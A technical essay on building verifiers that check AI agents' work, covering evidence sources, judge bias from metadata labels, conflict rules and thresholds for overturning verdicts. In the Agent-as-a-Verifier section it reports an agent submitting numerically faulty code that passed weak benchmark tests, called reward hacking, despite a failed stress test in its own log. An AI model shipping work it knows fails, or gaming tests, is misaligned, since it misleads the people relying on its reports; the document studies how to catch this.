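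When only a recording of the run was available, the deciding fact was sometimes in the recording but not on the final screen. One agent's final screen showed cheap shoes, but the page's accessibility tree, a structured description that screen readers use, showed that the agent had run a keyword search instead of opening the category page and that some prices were over the limit. Another agent recommended a park, but a map from 18 steps earlier showed a closer one that two of three judges had missed. These cases were selected, so they illustrate how extra evidence can decide a verdict but not how often it does.

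Screenshots can miss faults, because a web page can look fine while its buttons do nothing, its mobile layout breaks or an error appears after a click (*HTMLCure*, 2026). The *HTMLCure* evaluator therefore opens the page in a browser, changes the viewing conditions and tries common interactions before a model judges the appearance. For *WebDevJudge* (2025), annotators attempted tasks on live web applications. Of the tasks that proved impossible, 35.9% failed because an element did not work and 30.9% because an element was missing. A screenshot could show that a tab is missing but is unlikely to show that a text box ignores typing.

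*VideoVIBE* (2026) tests how well models diagnose faults in generated websites, using the source code and a video of someone interacting with the site. In a controlled comparison, removing the video lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 64.5 to 54.8 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 63.9 to 51.5. The largest losses were in judging layout and where links and buttons lead. In the full multi-step system, removing the step that checks the code lowered the score from 71.7 to 66.4. Because another part of the system could still look at the code, this drop measures only the value of having a dedicated step to check it.

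Accuracy on combined inputs gives an indirect indication of whether two kinds of input lead to different errors. Tian, Chen and Queiroz (2026), in *HIRA*, classified scanned documents by finding similar ones that already had labels. They matched either the page image or the text that software had extracted from it, by keywords or by meaning. The scores are macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the classes:

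| Documents | Keywords | Meaning of text | Image | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents, 10 classes | 0.476 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Trade-finance documents, 80 classes | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.391 | 0.502 |

The text added almost nothing to the image on the office documents, but on the trade-finance documents the combination beat the best single method by 11 points, which suggests that the methods failed on different documents. Checking this directly would require the table of joint errors, and these are search methods, not language-model verifiers. Still, the contrast is a good reason to measure the benefit of a second modality on the documents at hand rather than assume it from another collection.

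A reviewer who has the right image may still miss the relevant detail. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that human annotators had accepted and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true failure rate among accepted runs could be from about 14% to 44%. Even so, a developer who uses human labels of agent runs to measure overlap should recheck some of them first.

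### Useful records and biasing labels

The migration log is metadata, meaning information about an item that is not part of its content. Other examples are dates, file histories, database records, provenance and past corrections. Some metadata helps a verifier find the truth, but some only biases it toward a verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, demonstrated the second effect with invented labels. Six models chose the better of two responses to 100 factual questions and 100 creative-writing prompts. A label might date one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. Marioriyad and colleagues then swapped the labels, left the text unchanged, and measured how far the choices moved toward the favored label. The table gives the shift on creative writing in percentage points:

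| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

On factual questions, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, more than on creative writing. Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects. All six models are fairly old, and results from 100 pairs per dataset are quite noisy, but shifts of 65 or 74 points are far too large to be noise.

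The models' explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced their choices. On creative writing, no model mentioned the human or machine label in more than 1.5% of its explanations. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its explanations, although swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. A developer can therefore test whether a label biases a verifier by swapping the label and checking whether the verifier's choices change, rather than by reading its explanations.

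A simple test for whether metadata belongs in the prompt is whether changing it, with the content unchanged, would change the correct verdict. The migration log belongs there because the billing change would be sound if the log listed the conversion as complete. A story's quality doesn't depend on its author's education, so a verifier judging the story doesn't need that information. The same metadata can matter for one claim and not another. For example, a document's date is relevant to whether it describes the current version of a program, but not to whether its arithmetic is right.

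Expertise is a harder case, because an expert's authorship is some evidence for a claim that the verifier can't check. But it also gives the verifier a reason to accept the claim without examining it, and if the first pass was also told that the author is an expert, both passes will be biased toward accepting the claim. It seems safer to leave out the author's status and give the verifier whatever the expert relied on.

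Past corrections are especially promising because they record errors the system has made. Tian and colleagues' full system sends doubtful documents to a language-model verifier, along with similar documents that already have labels. It also sends the verifier terms that, in earlier corrections, distinguished pairs of labels the system often confuses. This suits trade finance, where two documents of different types may share most of their text and differ in a single stamped clause.

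On the 80-class collection, a language model working without the retrieved examples scored 0.622. The full system scored 0.792 before anyone corrected it and 0.855 after 1,945 corrections. (One passage of the paper credits the 0.792 to document search alone, but the baseline results put search alone at 0.502.) About three-quarters of the gain came before any corrections, when the system had the 648 labelled documents it started with. The corrections also came with other updates to the search index, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of showing them to the verifier.

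Corrections can also introduce errors, because a wrong one becomes evidence in later cases. This system can give a correction up to ten times the weight of an ordinary example. Tian and colleagues limit the damage by capping the weights and letting old entries fade. If their verifier proposes a label that is missing from the retrieved examples, the system also sends the document to a person rather than accepting the label.

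### Searching for evidence against a claim

Ordinary document search favors text that resembles the query, so a query with a false premise tends to return documents that share that premise. A search for the health benefits of eating glass, for example, may turn up satire. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) is meant to counter this by searching for evidence against an answer.

GPT-4o first drafts an answer from ordinary search results, then writes new queries meant to find passages that would refute the draft. A smaller model, trained to recognize contradictions, estimates the probability that each passage contradicts the draft. If the probability for any passage reaches 0.5, GPT-4o rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. In one example, the draft recommended defibrillation for a patient whose heart had flatlined. The second search found medical guidelines that recommend CPR instead,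 and the system corrected the answer.

Ravishankara tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Every method searched the same frozen collection of documents, with no live web access and at most two searches per question. The comparison methods were Self-RAG, in which a model grades whether the passages are relevant and support its answer, and CRAG, which can search again when the first results look poor. The study ran the full test on two collections:

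| Collection | Self-RAG | CRAG | FVA-RAG | FVA-RAG drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.11% | 71.36% | 79.80% | 24.5% |
| With extra counter-evidence | 72.22% | 73.93% | 80.05% | 29.3% |

On the second collection, FVA-RAG was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong and wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. These counts imply that both were wrong on 103 questions, compared with about 45 if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation (φ) of about 0.39. Their errors therefore overlapped considerably even though FVA-RAG searched for counter-evidence. Some of this overlap may come from the scoring, since GPT-4o also graded the answers and could have marked the same correct answer wrong for both methods.

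It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the search. On 21 questions about myths and fairytales, FVA-RAG got eight more right than Self-RAG but flagged only five of its own drafts. On 26 questions about the paranormal, it got eight more right and flagged six. At least some of the advantage must have come from something else, such as better first drafts. Ravishankara also ran Self-RAG by prompting GPT-4o instead of using the original method's specially trained model, so these scores are little evidence of how well Self-RAG performs at its best.

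The extra counter-evidence in the second collection raised the number of flagged drafts from 200 to 239, but right answers rose only from 652 to 654. This result is a reason to be wary of one-sided searches, because a search for contradictions can find them for true claims too, especially on subjects that attract cranks. Here, a single passage is enough to trigger a rewrite. The method has an advantage on TruthfulQA because the questions are about misconceptions that people have already debunked in print.

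A better test would vary the question and the evidence separately, using four versions. In two, the verifier would try to refute each draft, once with the original passages and once with the new ones. In the other two, it would answer an ordinary question about the same two sets of passages. The test would also need many correct drafts, to show how many the search makes worse. Whatever the results, retrieval can only help with facts recorded in the collection, so it can't reveal whether an agent saved a file.

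### Checks that a model can propose but not pass

The verifier has to look for the file to find out whether the agent saved it. A model still has to choose the check and interpret the result, and it can do either badly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among six model roles, none of which can award a pass.

The first role breaks the agent's run into claims, and the second lists the conditions that must be true for each claim to hold. For the final result, the second role sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, not the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given. A critic then looks for a case where the conditions hold but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails. Three further roles propose a check for each condition, run it and review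 whether it was adequate. An ordinary program then computes the verdict from the results using fixed rules.

The rules distinguish "record" evidence, which comes from the log of the agent's actions, from "world" evidence, which comes from the files and programs it delivered. Log entries cannot settle a condition that requires world evidence. If all the evidence for the final result comes from the log, the verdict is "unverified", even if every check succeeded. A crashed or unavailable check never counts in the agent's favor. Only conclusive evidence can refute a result.

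Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five recorded runs per task. They rebuilt the final state of each run by replaying its commands, then had the verifier choose one run per task. It chose a successful run on 30 of the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. A verifier that scores transcripts did so on 24 with the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and on about 28 with a different model.

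The comparison favors the new system in two ways. A task counted as a success if any of the top-ranked runs had passed, and the new system's five possible verdicts are more likely to produce ties than the transcript scorer's finely graded scores. The new system also took tens of minutes per run, while the transcript scorer took seconds per comparison. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from inspecting the delivered state and how much from extra work.

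When the same verifier checked claims while the agent was still working, the agent solved more tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier | Solved only with verifier / only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

The verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks it could send the agent back to work up to three times. The extra time and attempts alone might have raised the scores. On one FrontierMath problem, however, the correction did depend on the check. The agent's answer was off by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect, but the verifier refuted it with a mathematical argument and the agent then corrected it.

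In another case, running the code exposed an error that the benchmark's tests had missed. The task was to write a fast routine that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips. The submitted code used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with entries ranging from below 1 to above 10²³, on which rounding turned a small but necessary number into zero. The code then returned a vector that failed the task's condition. The benchmark had given the code full marks because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it could equally be an unintentional numerical bug. The agent's log showed a similar failure in a late stress test, but the agent submitted the code anyway.

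The verifier failed on six tasks. In two, it passed a bad run because its checks relied on something the agent had produced. For example, when the task was to recover a damaged database, the verifier compared the result with the agent's own repaired copy. In two others, it rejected the only good run because it read the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role fixed some errors in other runs, but not the circular database check.

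The circular check fails in the same way as the billing comment. If the agent repaired the database wrongly, a verifier that relies on the repaired database repeats the agent's mistake, even though reading it is a new action. Evidence makes a second pass more independent only if it comes from something the first pass's error could not have affected, such as a copy of the database from before the agent started.

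### Tools that do not catch wrong answers

Huang (2026) reports much less encouraging results in *ReFlect*, which tested nine ways of checking answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to 300 problems in areas such as mathematics, software repair and finance. The checks included asking a model for its opinion, running code, applying format rules and using GPT-4o mini as a separate verifier. Every check had a reported false-accept rate between 76% and 98%. Huang concludes that the weakness lies in asking a model to verify its own free text, and that GPT-4o mini's rates (84% and 90%) rule out correlated errors as the explanation.

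The figures are hard to interpret because it isn't clear what they are percentages of. In the abstract, the rate appears to be the share of wrong answers that a check accepted, but the appendix calls it the share of problems on which a check accepted a wrong answer. It could also be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Average scores with these checks were about 17–22%, and any answer without full marks counted as wrong, so roughly four answers in five were wrong to begin with. If the percentages are shares of accepted answers, a check that accepted everything would have a rate of about 80%. The results would then show that accepted answers were barely more likely to be correct than answers overall, and the high figures would mostly reflect how hard the problems were.

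One of the nine checks combined format rules with an "oracle" that had access to the correct answers, yet its rate was 87% for both models. A verifier that knows the right answer and uses it should accept almost no wrong ones. Lack of evidence can't explain that figure, so it probably comes from how the system used the oracle or counted partial credit. The same problem could affect the other eight rates.

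Even if the rates are correct, most of these checks gave the verifier little new evidence about the answer. Format rules can't distinguish a well-formed wrong answer from a right one. GPT-4o mini saw only the problem and the proposed answer, so Huang changed the model but not the evidence. Using another model doesn't rule out correlated errors either, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. Running code is the most troubling failure, with rates of 79% and 91%. Possibly the model misread the problem and then wrote a test with the same misreading, but the published figures don't show whether that happened.

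In Huang's results, using Python to calculate the answers to the mathematics and finance problems did raise the average score, from 18.7% for the best earlier version of that system to 28.0%. But the code replaced the model's own calculation rather than checking it. It also made errors more repeatable. When the code-based version got a problem wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs 31% of the time with Llama and 25% with Qwen, compared with about 21% for each model answering directly. A faulty program gives the same faulty result each time, so rerunning it does not reveal the error.

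A tool provides useful evidence only if its output tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and that evidence can be narrow. For example, another of Huang's tools forced software patches into a valid format and raised their "structural quality" from 0% to between 82% and 87%, but this measure does not test whether a patch fixes the bug.

### When sources disagree

A verifier with several sources needs a rule for when they conflict. Siding with the majority is a poor rule, because a comment, a design document and the first pass's explanation may all repeat the same mistake about the price column. The migration log should outweigh all three, because it records what happened to the database.

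Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIR-Fin*, make this kind of judgment explicit. Their system answers questions about Bangladesh Bank's annual report, in which the same figure may appear in a table, a chart and a paragraph. It breaks each question into claims and weights the sources by the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Table | Calculated figure | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
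| Trend | 0.45 | – | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Cause | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | – |

The system multiplies each source's weight by the system's confidence in the evidence from that source, then chooses the evidence with the highest product. Suppose it has confidence 0.5 in a figure from a table and 0.95 in a different figure from a chart. For an exact number, it chooses the table's figure, because the products are 0.275 for the table and 0.048 for the chart. With equal weights, it would choose the chart's figure. For a trend, the table and the chart do have equal weights, so the system chooses the reading it is more confident in.

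The same weights determine which claims go to a debate between two model roles. The system adds the weights of all sources with some evidence for the claim and skips the debate if the total is at least 0.75. One paragraph of text is therefore enough for a claim about a cause to skip the debate, a limitation Faria and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also doesn't account for disagreement between sources. A claim about an exact number gets a total of 0.85 from a table and a calculated figure, so it skips the debate even if the two figures conflict. A designer who copies the weights should add a separate test for conflict.

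Faria and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions, removing one part at a time. Faithfulness is a model's score for how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer:

| Version | Faithfulness | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.889 | 59.2% |
| Without source weights | 0.883 | 58.5% |
| Without the grounding check before debate | 0.857 | 54.8% |
| Without the final audit | 0.845 | 56.1% |
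| Without debate | 0.770 | 52.4% |

The weights changed the winning source in 51.5% of contested decisions, but removing them reduced the number of correct answers by only three or four out of 500. This is probably because the sources often agree, so the answer is the same whichever one wins. The model that writes the answer also sees the other evidence, with the winning source placed first. Faithfulness is a weak test of the weights because an answer that follows the wrong source is still supported by a source. The study would need results on real conflicts alone to show whether the weights favor the correct source.

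This evidence doesn't justify copying the numbers, which Faria and colleagues set by hand for one family of documents. The more useful idea is to decide which source has authority over which kind of claim before seeing whose side it takes. For code and computer-use agents, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Question | Source with authority | Source that cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent save? | The file or database after the run | The agent's report |
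| What could the user see? | The rendered screen at that step | The source code |
| Does the button work? | A click in a live copy | A screenshot |
| Does the code fail on this input? | A run on that input | A comment in the code |
| Which version was in use? | The deployment history | The newest date on a page |
| What did the user want? | The original request | The agent's summary of the task |

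When two sources of equal authority conflict, the verifier should first check that they describe the same thing. Two correct figures may cover different fiscal years or use different units, and two database readings may come from before and after an update. The verifier should also check whether one source is a copy of the other. If the conflict remains, it should report the conflict with both pieces of evidence, because choosing one would hide the fact that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

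## Setting the burden of proof for overturning a verdict

Even with a good question and new evidence, a second pass will object to some correct verdicts, so the designer has to decide how strong an objection must be to change the first verdict. The second pass will overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones if the bar is too low, and will change almost nothing if it is too high.

### The overturn rule

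Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right. Let h be the share of wrong verdicts that the second pass corrects, and f the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. Per item, the second pass makes (1−p)·h good overturns and p·f bad ones. If a bad overturn costs L times what a good one gains, overturning pays only if (1−p)·h is greater than L·p·f, which is the same as:

h/f > L·p/(1−p)

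For the 1,000 code changes with 850 right labels, p/(1−p) is 5.67. The verifier must therefore be more than 5.67 times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one when L = 1, and more than 17 times as likely when L = 3. The equally accurate, independent second pass from the earlier example has a ratio of exactly 5.67, so always replacing the first label with the second would gain nothing.

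The table compares a loose and a strict bar for the same verifier:

| | Loose bar | Strict bar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected (h) | 60% | 35% |
| Right labels broken (f) | 10% | 1.5% |
| h/f | 6 | 23.3 |
| Labels fixed, of 150 | 90 | about 52 |
| Labels broken, of 850 | 85 | about 13 |
| Net gain at L = 1 | 5 | about 40 |
| Net gain at L = 3 | −165 | about 14 |

At L = 1 the loose bar narrowly passes the test, but it is still a worse choice than the strict bar, because switching to it adds about 37 good overturns and 72 bad ones. A designer should therefore apply the rule to the extra overturns from each relaxation as well as to the total.

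The rule also gives a threshold for a single case. If the evidence gives a probability q that the first verdict is wrong, overturning it has an expected gain of q and an expected loss of L·(1−q), so overturning is worthwhile when q is above L/(1+L). That threshold is 50% at L = 1, 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. Under the loose bar, 51% of overturns are good, compared with 80% under the strict one.

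A more accurate first pass raises the required ratio. If it made 80 errors instead of 150, the ratio at L = 3 would rise from 17 to 34.5. With the same h and f, the strict bar would then fix 28 labels and break about 14, a net loss at L = 3. In practice, h would probably fall as well, since the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

Each first verdict should have its own figures. In the earlier joint-error example, "sound" labels were right 77% of the time and "defective" labels were always right, so overturning a "defective" label could only do harm. The amount of harm also differs, because wrongly overturning "defective" may put a bug into the program, while wrongly overturning "sound" may only waste half an hour of a developer's time.

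With two labels, changing a wrong one always makes it right. With three or more, an overturn can replace one error with another, so h should count only the overturns that end in the right verdict. Counting every changed error can make a second pass look more useful than it is.

### A verdict that stands unless a hearing succeeds

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a burden of proof that favors the first verdict in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They used 300 factual claims, each with a fixed set of passages, and four labels: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. One model call, the judge, gave the first verdict. A hearing then examined the same passages without access to this verdict.

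In the hearing, two model calls propose findings for or against the claim, and each finding must quote a passage. A program checks that the quoted passage exists. Another call, the auditor, reads the quotation without knowing which side it is meant to help, and states what it establishes. The program admits the finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposed finding and no other rule blocks it. If the admitted findings all favor the same side, the hearing issues a certificate with that side's verdict, which replaces the judge's. If the program admits no finding, the hearing abstains and the judge's verdict stands.

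With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 in every role, the judge was right on 186 claims and the hearing issued 166 certificates, most of which agreed with the judge. The published counts imply that the other 34 corrected 16 errors, broke 7 right verdicts and replaced one wrong verdict with another 11 times. Two of the 16 corrections were on claims for which the judge had returned no usable verdict. The hearing corrected 14% of the judge's errors and broke 3.8% of its right verdicts, so the ratio of the two rates was 3.7. With p at 0.62, the required ratio is 1.63·L, so this burden of proof is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad overturn is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a good one.

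The choice of default verdict when the hearing abstained had a larger effect than the overturns. Keeping the judge's verdict in those cases gave 195 right answers, while counting them as "not enough information" gave 164, because the hearing abstained on 132 claims and the judge had been right on 63 of them.

Pavlíček and colleagues predicted that certificates would overturn at most 2% of a judge's right verdicts, but they overturned between 3.8% and 5.1% in all six model combinations tested. Certificates led to nine more correctly judged claims, which was no larger than the gain from asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict. That method gave 196 right answers at a similar cost. The evidence requirement did leave a record that a person can inspect.

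The hearing added the most right verdicts when its errors overlapped least with the judge's. A 27-billion-parameter judge got 156 verdicts right on its own. Certificates from a hearing with a 9-billion-parameter auditor corrected 37 of its errors and overturned 7 right verdicts, raising the total to 186. The overlap between the certificates' errors and the judge's was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means errors coincide no more than accuracy predicts and 1 means they always coincide. The overlap was 0.65 when the small model filled every role. Six combinations are too few to establish a pattern, and the small judge reached 186 by itself. A weak first pass leaves more for a second pass to fix, but replacing the first pass may take less compute.

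### Evidence that a program can check

Requiring a citation prevents a verifier from overturning a verdict on a vague suspicion, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim. In another part of the study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the passages said that an unrelated story came from a prank website called React 365. Both proposing calls quoted this as evidence against the claim, and the auditor agreed. The program could confirm that the quotation was in the passage but not that it was about the claim, so it certified the claim as refuted.

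The all-9B hearing issued 38 such certificates on the 300 claims. Many gave the right verdict, so some of the leftover passages may have been relevant, or the models may have relied on information learned in training. Either way, the test is worth copying. A designer can remove the decisive record from a set of cases and count how often the verifier still reports enough evidence to overturn.

A rigid rule can also block good evidence. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the passages gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one hearing, both proposers quoted all three figures, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the program required any time period used in a numerical comparison to appear in the claim. The claim mentioned no period, so the hearing ended in an abstention. The default still gave the right result, because the judge had already answered "refuted".

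An instruction to require "sufficient evidence" leaves the model to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, one claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the passage described their sentences without naming them. The smaller auditor accepted this as support and the larger one did not. From the same set of proposing models, the larger auditor admitted 68 supporting findings and the smaller one 106. It is better to specify in the instruction whether a passage must name the people or whether a clear match of events is enough.

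For code, a counterexample is often a better requirement than a quotation. A "sound" label changes only if a program runs the function on the verifier's input and gets the wrong result. The verifier can misread the specification, so it should also have to cite the line that defines the expected result.

The same requirement doesn't work in reverse, because one passing input does not prove that a function is sound. The verifier can rerun an alleged failure and show that it does not occur, but this only removes the stated reason for a "defective" label. The designer then must decide whether the unsupported label should stand, change to "sound" or go to a fresh check.

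### Missing records and contradictions

A failure to find a supporting record is much weaker evidence than a record that contradicts the verdict. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured the difference on bibliographic citations, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. They looked up the title of each citation in three databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, and applied three rules to the same results. The last row of the table shows their own checking tool, which also looks for contradictions, such as a record with the right title but different authors:

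| Rule for flagging a citation | Bad citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |
| All sources have no match, or one contradicts the citation | 82.0% | 5.1% | 16 |

Each database covers only part of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from one of them. Flagging a citation only when the paper is missing from all three removes most of the false flags. This rule can't catch a citation that gives a real paper the wrong authors or venue, because the title is still in the databases. Checking the citation for contradictions with the database records can catch these errors.

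The first three rows use identical lookups, so they isolate the effect of the rule. The tool in the fourth row uses its own lookups, so its score does not isolate that effect. Its development also overlapped with that of the benchmark's error categories, so Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat its score as an upper bound. The results are good evidence that absence from one source should not overturn a verdict, but weaker evidence on how much searching for contradictions adds.

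Even the best of these rules would be unsafe for overturning verdicts automatically in ordinary use. If every citation starts with the verdict "genuine" and 2% are bad, which the study treats as a realistic rate, p/(1−p) is 49. The best ratio in the table is 16, so about three flags in four would fall on genuine citations. A flag that only sends a citation to a person for review has much milder consequences than one that rejects a paper, so the designer can set a low bar for review and a much higher one for overturning the verdict.

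Database access alone did not give the models a sensible rule for when to flag a citation. According to the study, they tended to flag one as soon as a single lookup found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool flagged 43% of genuine citations, about 3.4 times its rate without one. One database also refused every query during the tests, and a verifier that treats a refusal as "no record found" counts a service failure as evidence against the citation. The code that runs the lookup should return "found", "not found" and "lookup failed" as different results, and a failed lookup should never count toward an overturn.

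### Why "be certain" does not set a threshold

Telling a model to be certain before overturning probably makes it more cautious, but the designer cannot tell how much more. At L = 3, the verifier should overturn when the first verdict has at least a 75% chance of being wrong. "Certain" might correspond to 60% for one model and 99% for another, or to no stable level.

In a test with 150 citations, four models and four prompts, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate can also change over time with the same wording. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, a change the study treats as drift in the hosted service.

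Asking for a named fault is more specific, but a model can name a fault that isn't there. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, told models to reject a plan only for a specific fault and never for uncertainty. Llama-3.3-70B's false rejections still rose from 19% for two-step plans to 94% for eight-step ones, partly because the longer plans didn't show the results of intermediate steps. This kind of instruction sets a real burden of proof only when something outside the model checks the fault.

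Spelling out when a verdict applies can help more than asking for certainty. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often judges choose a side when the evidence supports both and the correct label is "conflicting". Four recent models chose a side on 59–64% of such claims when the prompt only named the labels, and on 21–48% when it listed the conditions for "conflicting" and gave three examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether the detailed prompt produced more or fewer false "conflicting" verdicts, so some of the improvement could come from judges being readier to answer "conflicting" in general. The designer still has to measure the remaining error rate, because it can't be predicted from the prompt's wording.

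### Cut-offs based on confidence

A designer can set how confident a verifier must be to overturn a verdict by fitting a cut-off on labelled cases. The verifier scores each objection from 0 to 100. For each possible cut-off, the designer counts the good and bad overturns it would allow, with cases in the proportions expected in use. The designer picks the cut-off that maximises good overturns minus L times bad ones, where L is the number of good overturns needed to offset one bad one, and then checks it on a separate set of cases. A score of 75 need not mean a 75% chance of an error, as long as the chosen cut-off gives acceptable results.

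A confidence cut-off fails when the score does not distinguish right objections from wrong ones. In *HALLMARK*, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a median confidence of 0.95 whether their verdicts were right or wrong, so no cut-off could have helped much. Other models' scores were more useful. Setting aside the tenth of citations on which each model was least confident cut the false-alarm rate from 15.4% to 9.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 16.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

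Confidence may also reflect how strongly a model favors one side rather than whether it has accounted for the other. In one of Xu's examples, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the benchmark's label was "conflicting".

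The panel chose a side on 28 of the 150 claims with that label. Its average confidence on those 28 was 0.902, compared with 0.933 when it correctly chose a side on one-sided evidence. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 blocked 12 of the 28 unwarranted verdicts but also blocked 13 of 78 correct ones.

Some judges overrode evidence that they had listed themselves. In another of Xu's tests, each judge listed the items for and against a claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 claims labelled "conflicting", and on 18 of them its own list contained items for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on 23 of 33, and the two open-weight models did it less often, on 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. Xu's human recheck of the labels was not completed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. The result still shows that asking a judge for evidence on both sides does not ensure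 that its verdict will reflect that evidence.

One response is to let a program derive the verdict from the list, so that any unanswered item for the other side blocks an overturn. In a similar approach that Xu tried, a separate model call broke each claim into parts and recorded what the evidence showed about each, and fixed rules then produced the verdict. Accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%, because the rules couldn't distinguish important parts of a claim from minor ones. When the same check could only block a verdict, accuracy was 65%. A more moderate rule for a second pass would require the verifier to answer each opposing item with a citation and send the case onward if it can't.

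### Votes and vetoes

Requiring several calls to agree also raises the burden of proof, as in the proof-checking ensemble that needed 8 of 12 votes to accept. How much this helps depends on whether the calls make the same false objections. Suppose two verifiers each object to 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, and a label changes only if both object. If their objections are independent given the truth, the pair corrects 36% of wrong labels and breaks 1% of right ones. On the 1,000 changes, this fixes 54 labels and breaks 8 or 9, so requiring agreement is worthwhile even at L = 3.

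Now suppose the objections have a correlation of 0.3 on both right and wrong labels. By the formula for joint errors, the pair corrects 43% of wrong labels (about 65) and breaks 3.7% of right ones (about 31). The ratio of the two rates falls from 36 to about 12, which is enough at L = 1 but well below the 17 needed at L = 3.

The opposite rule is a minority veto, under which a single objection is enough to reject. With the same two verifiers and independent objections, it would fix 126 labels and break about 161, a loss even at L = 1. The veto suits verifiers that agree too readily. If three independent verifiers each objected to only 20% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones, one of them alone would fix 30 labels and break 8 or 9, while a veto by any of the three would fix about 73 and break about 25. The veto is better at L = 1, but at L = 3 it does slightly more harm than good.

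In Xu's panel of real models, two judges outvoted a dissenting third in 13 of the 27 unwarranted verdicts that had three valid votes. Letting any "conflicting" vote block the panel cut unwarranted verdicts from 28 to 15 of 150, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

Whether the veto is worth using depends on how common each kind of claim is. Xu's sample had a much larger share of conflicting claims than the benchmark normally does. In the benchmark's development set, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. If the veto blocked verdicts at the same rates there, it would prevent about three unwarranted verdicts and lose about 47 correct ones. It would label those 47 claims "conflicting", which may be less harmful than giving the opposite verdict, but the ratio is still poor unless someone reviews the blocked cases.

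### What "unknown" should do

A verifier that can only uphold or overturn a verdict cannot report that it lacks evidence. Adding "unknown" as a third answer helps only if the system has a rule for handling it.

Tomihari and Ichikawa keep missing evidence separate from evidence in favor in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a method that checks several candidate answers, tries to repair the best ones and then chooses again. For each requirement, the verifier divides its probability among "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown", and indicates whether the available evidence supports its judgment. A formula then sets the judgment's weight:

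weight = g × (1 − u) × (1 − H/log 3)

Here g is 1 if the judgment rests on evidence and 0 otherwise, u is the probability of "unknown", and H is the entropy, which is highest when the three probabilities are equal. The system multiplies the weight by the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "satisfied" to the probability of "violated" and adds the result to the requirement's log-odds.

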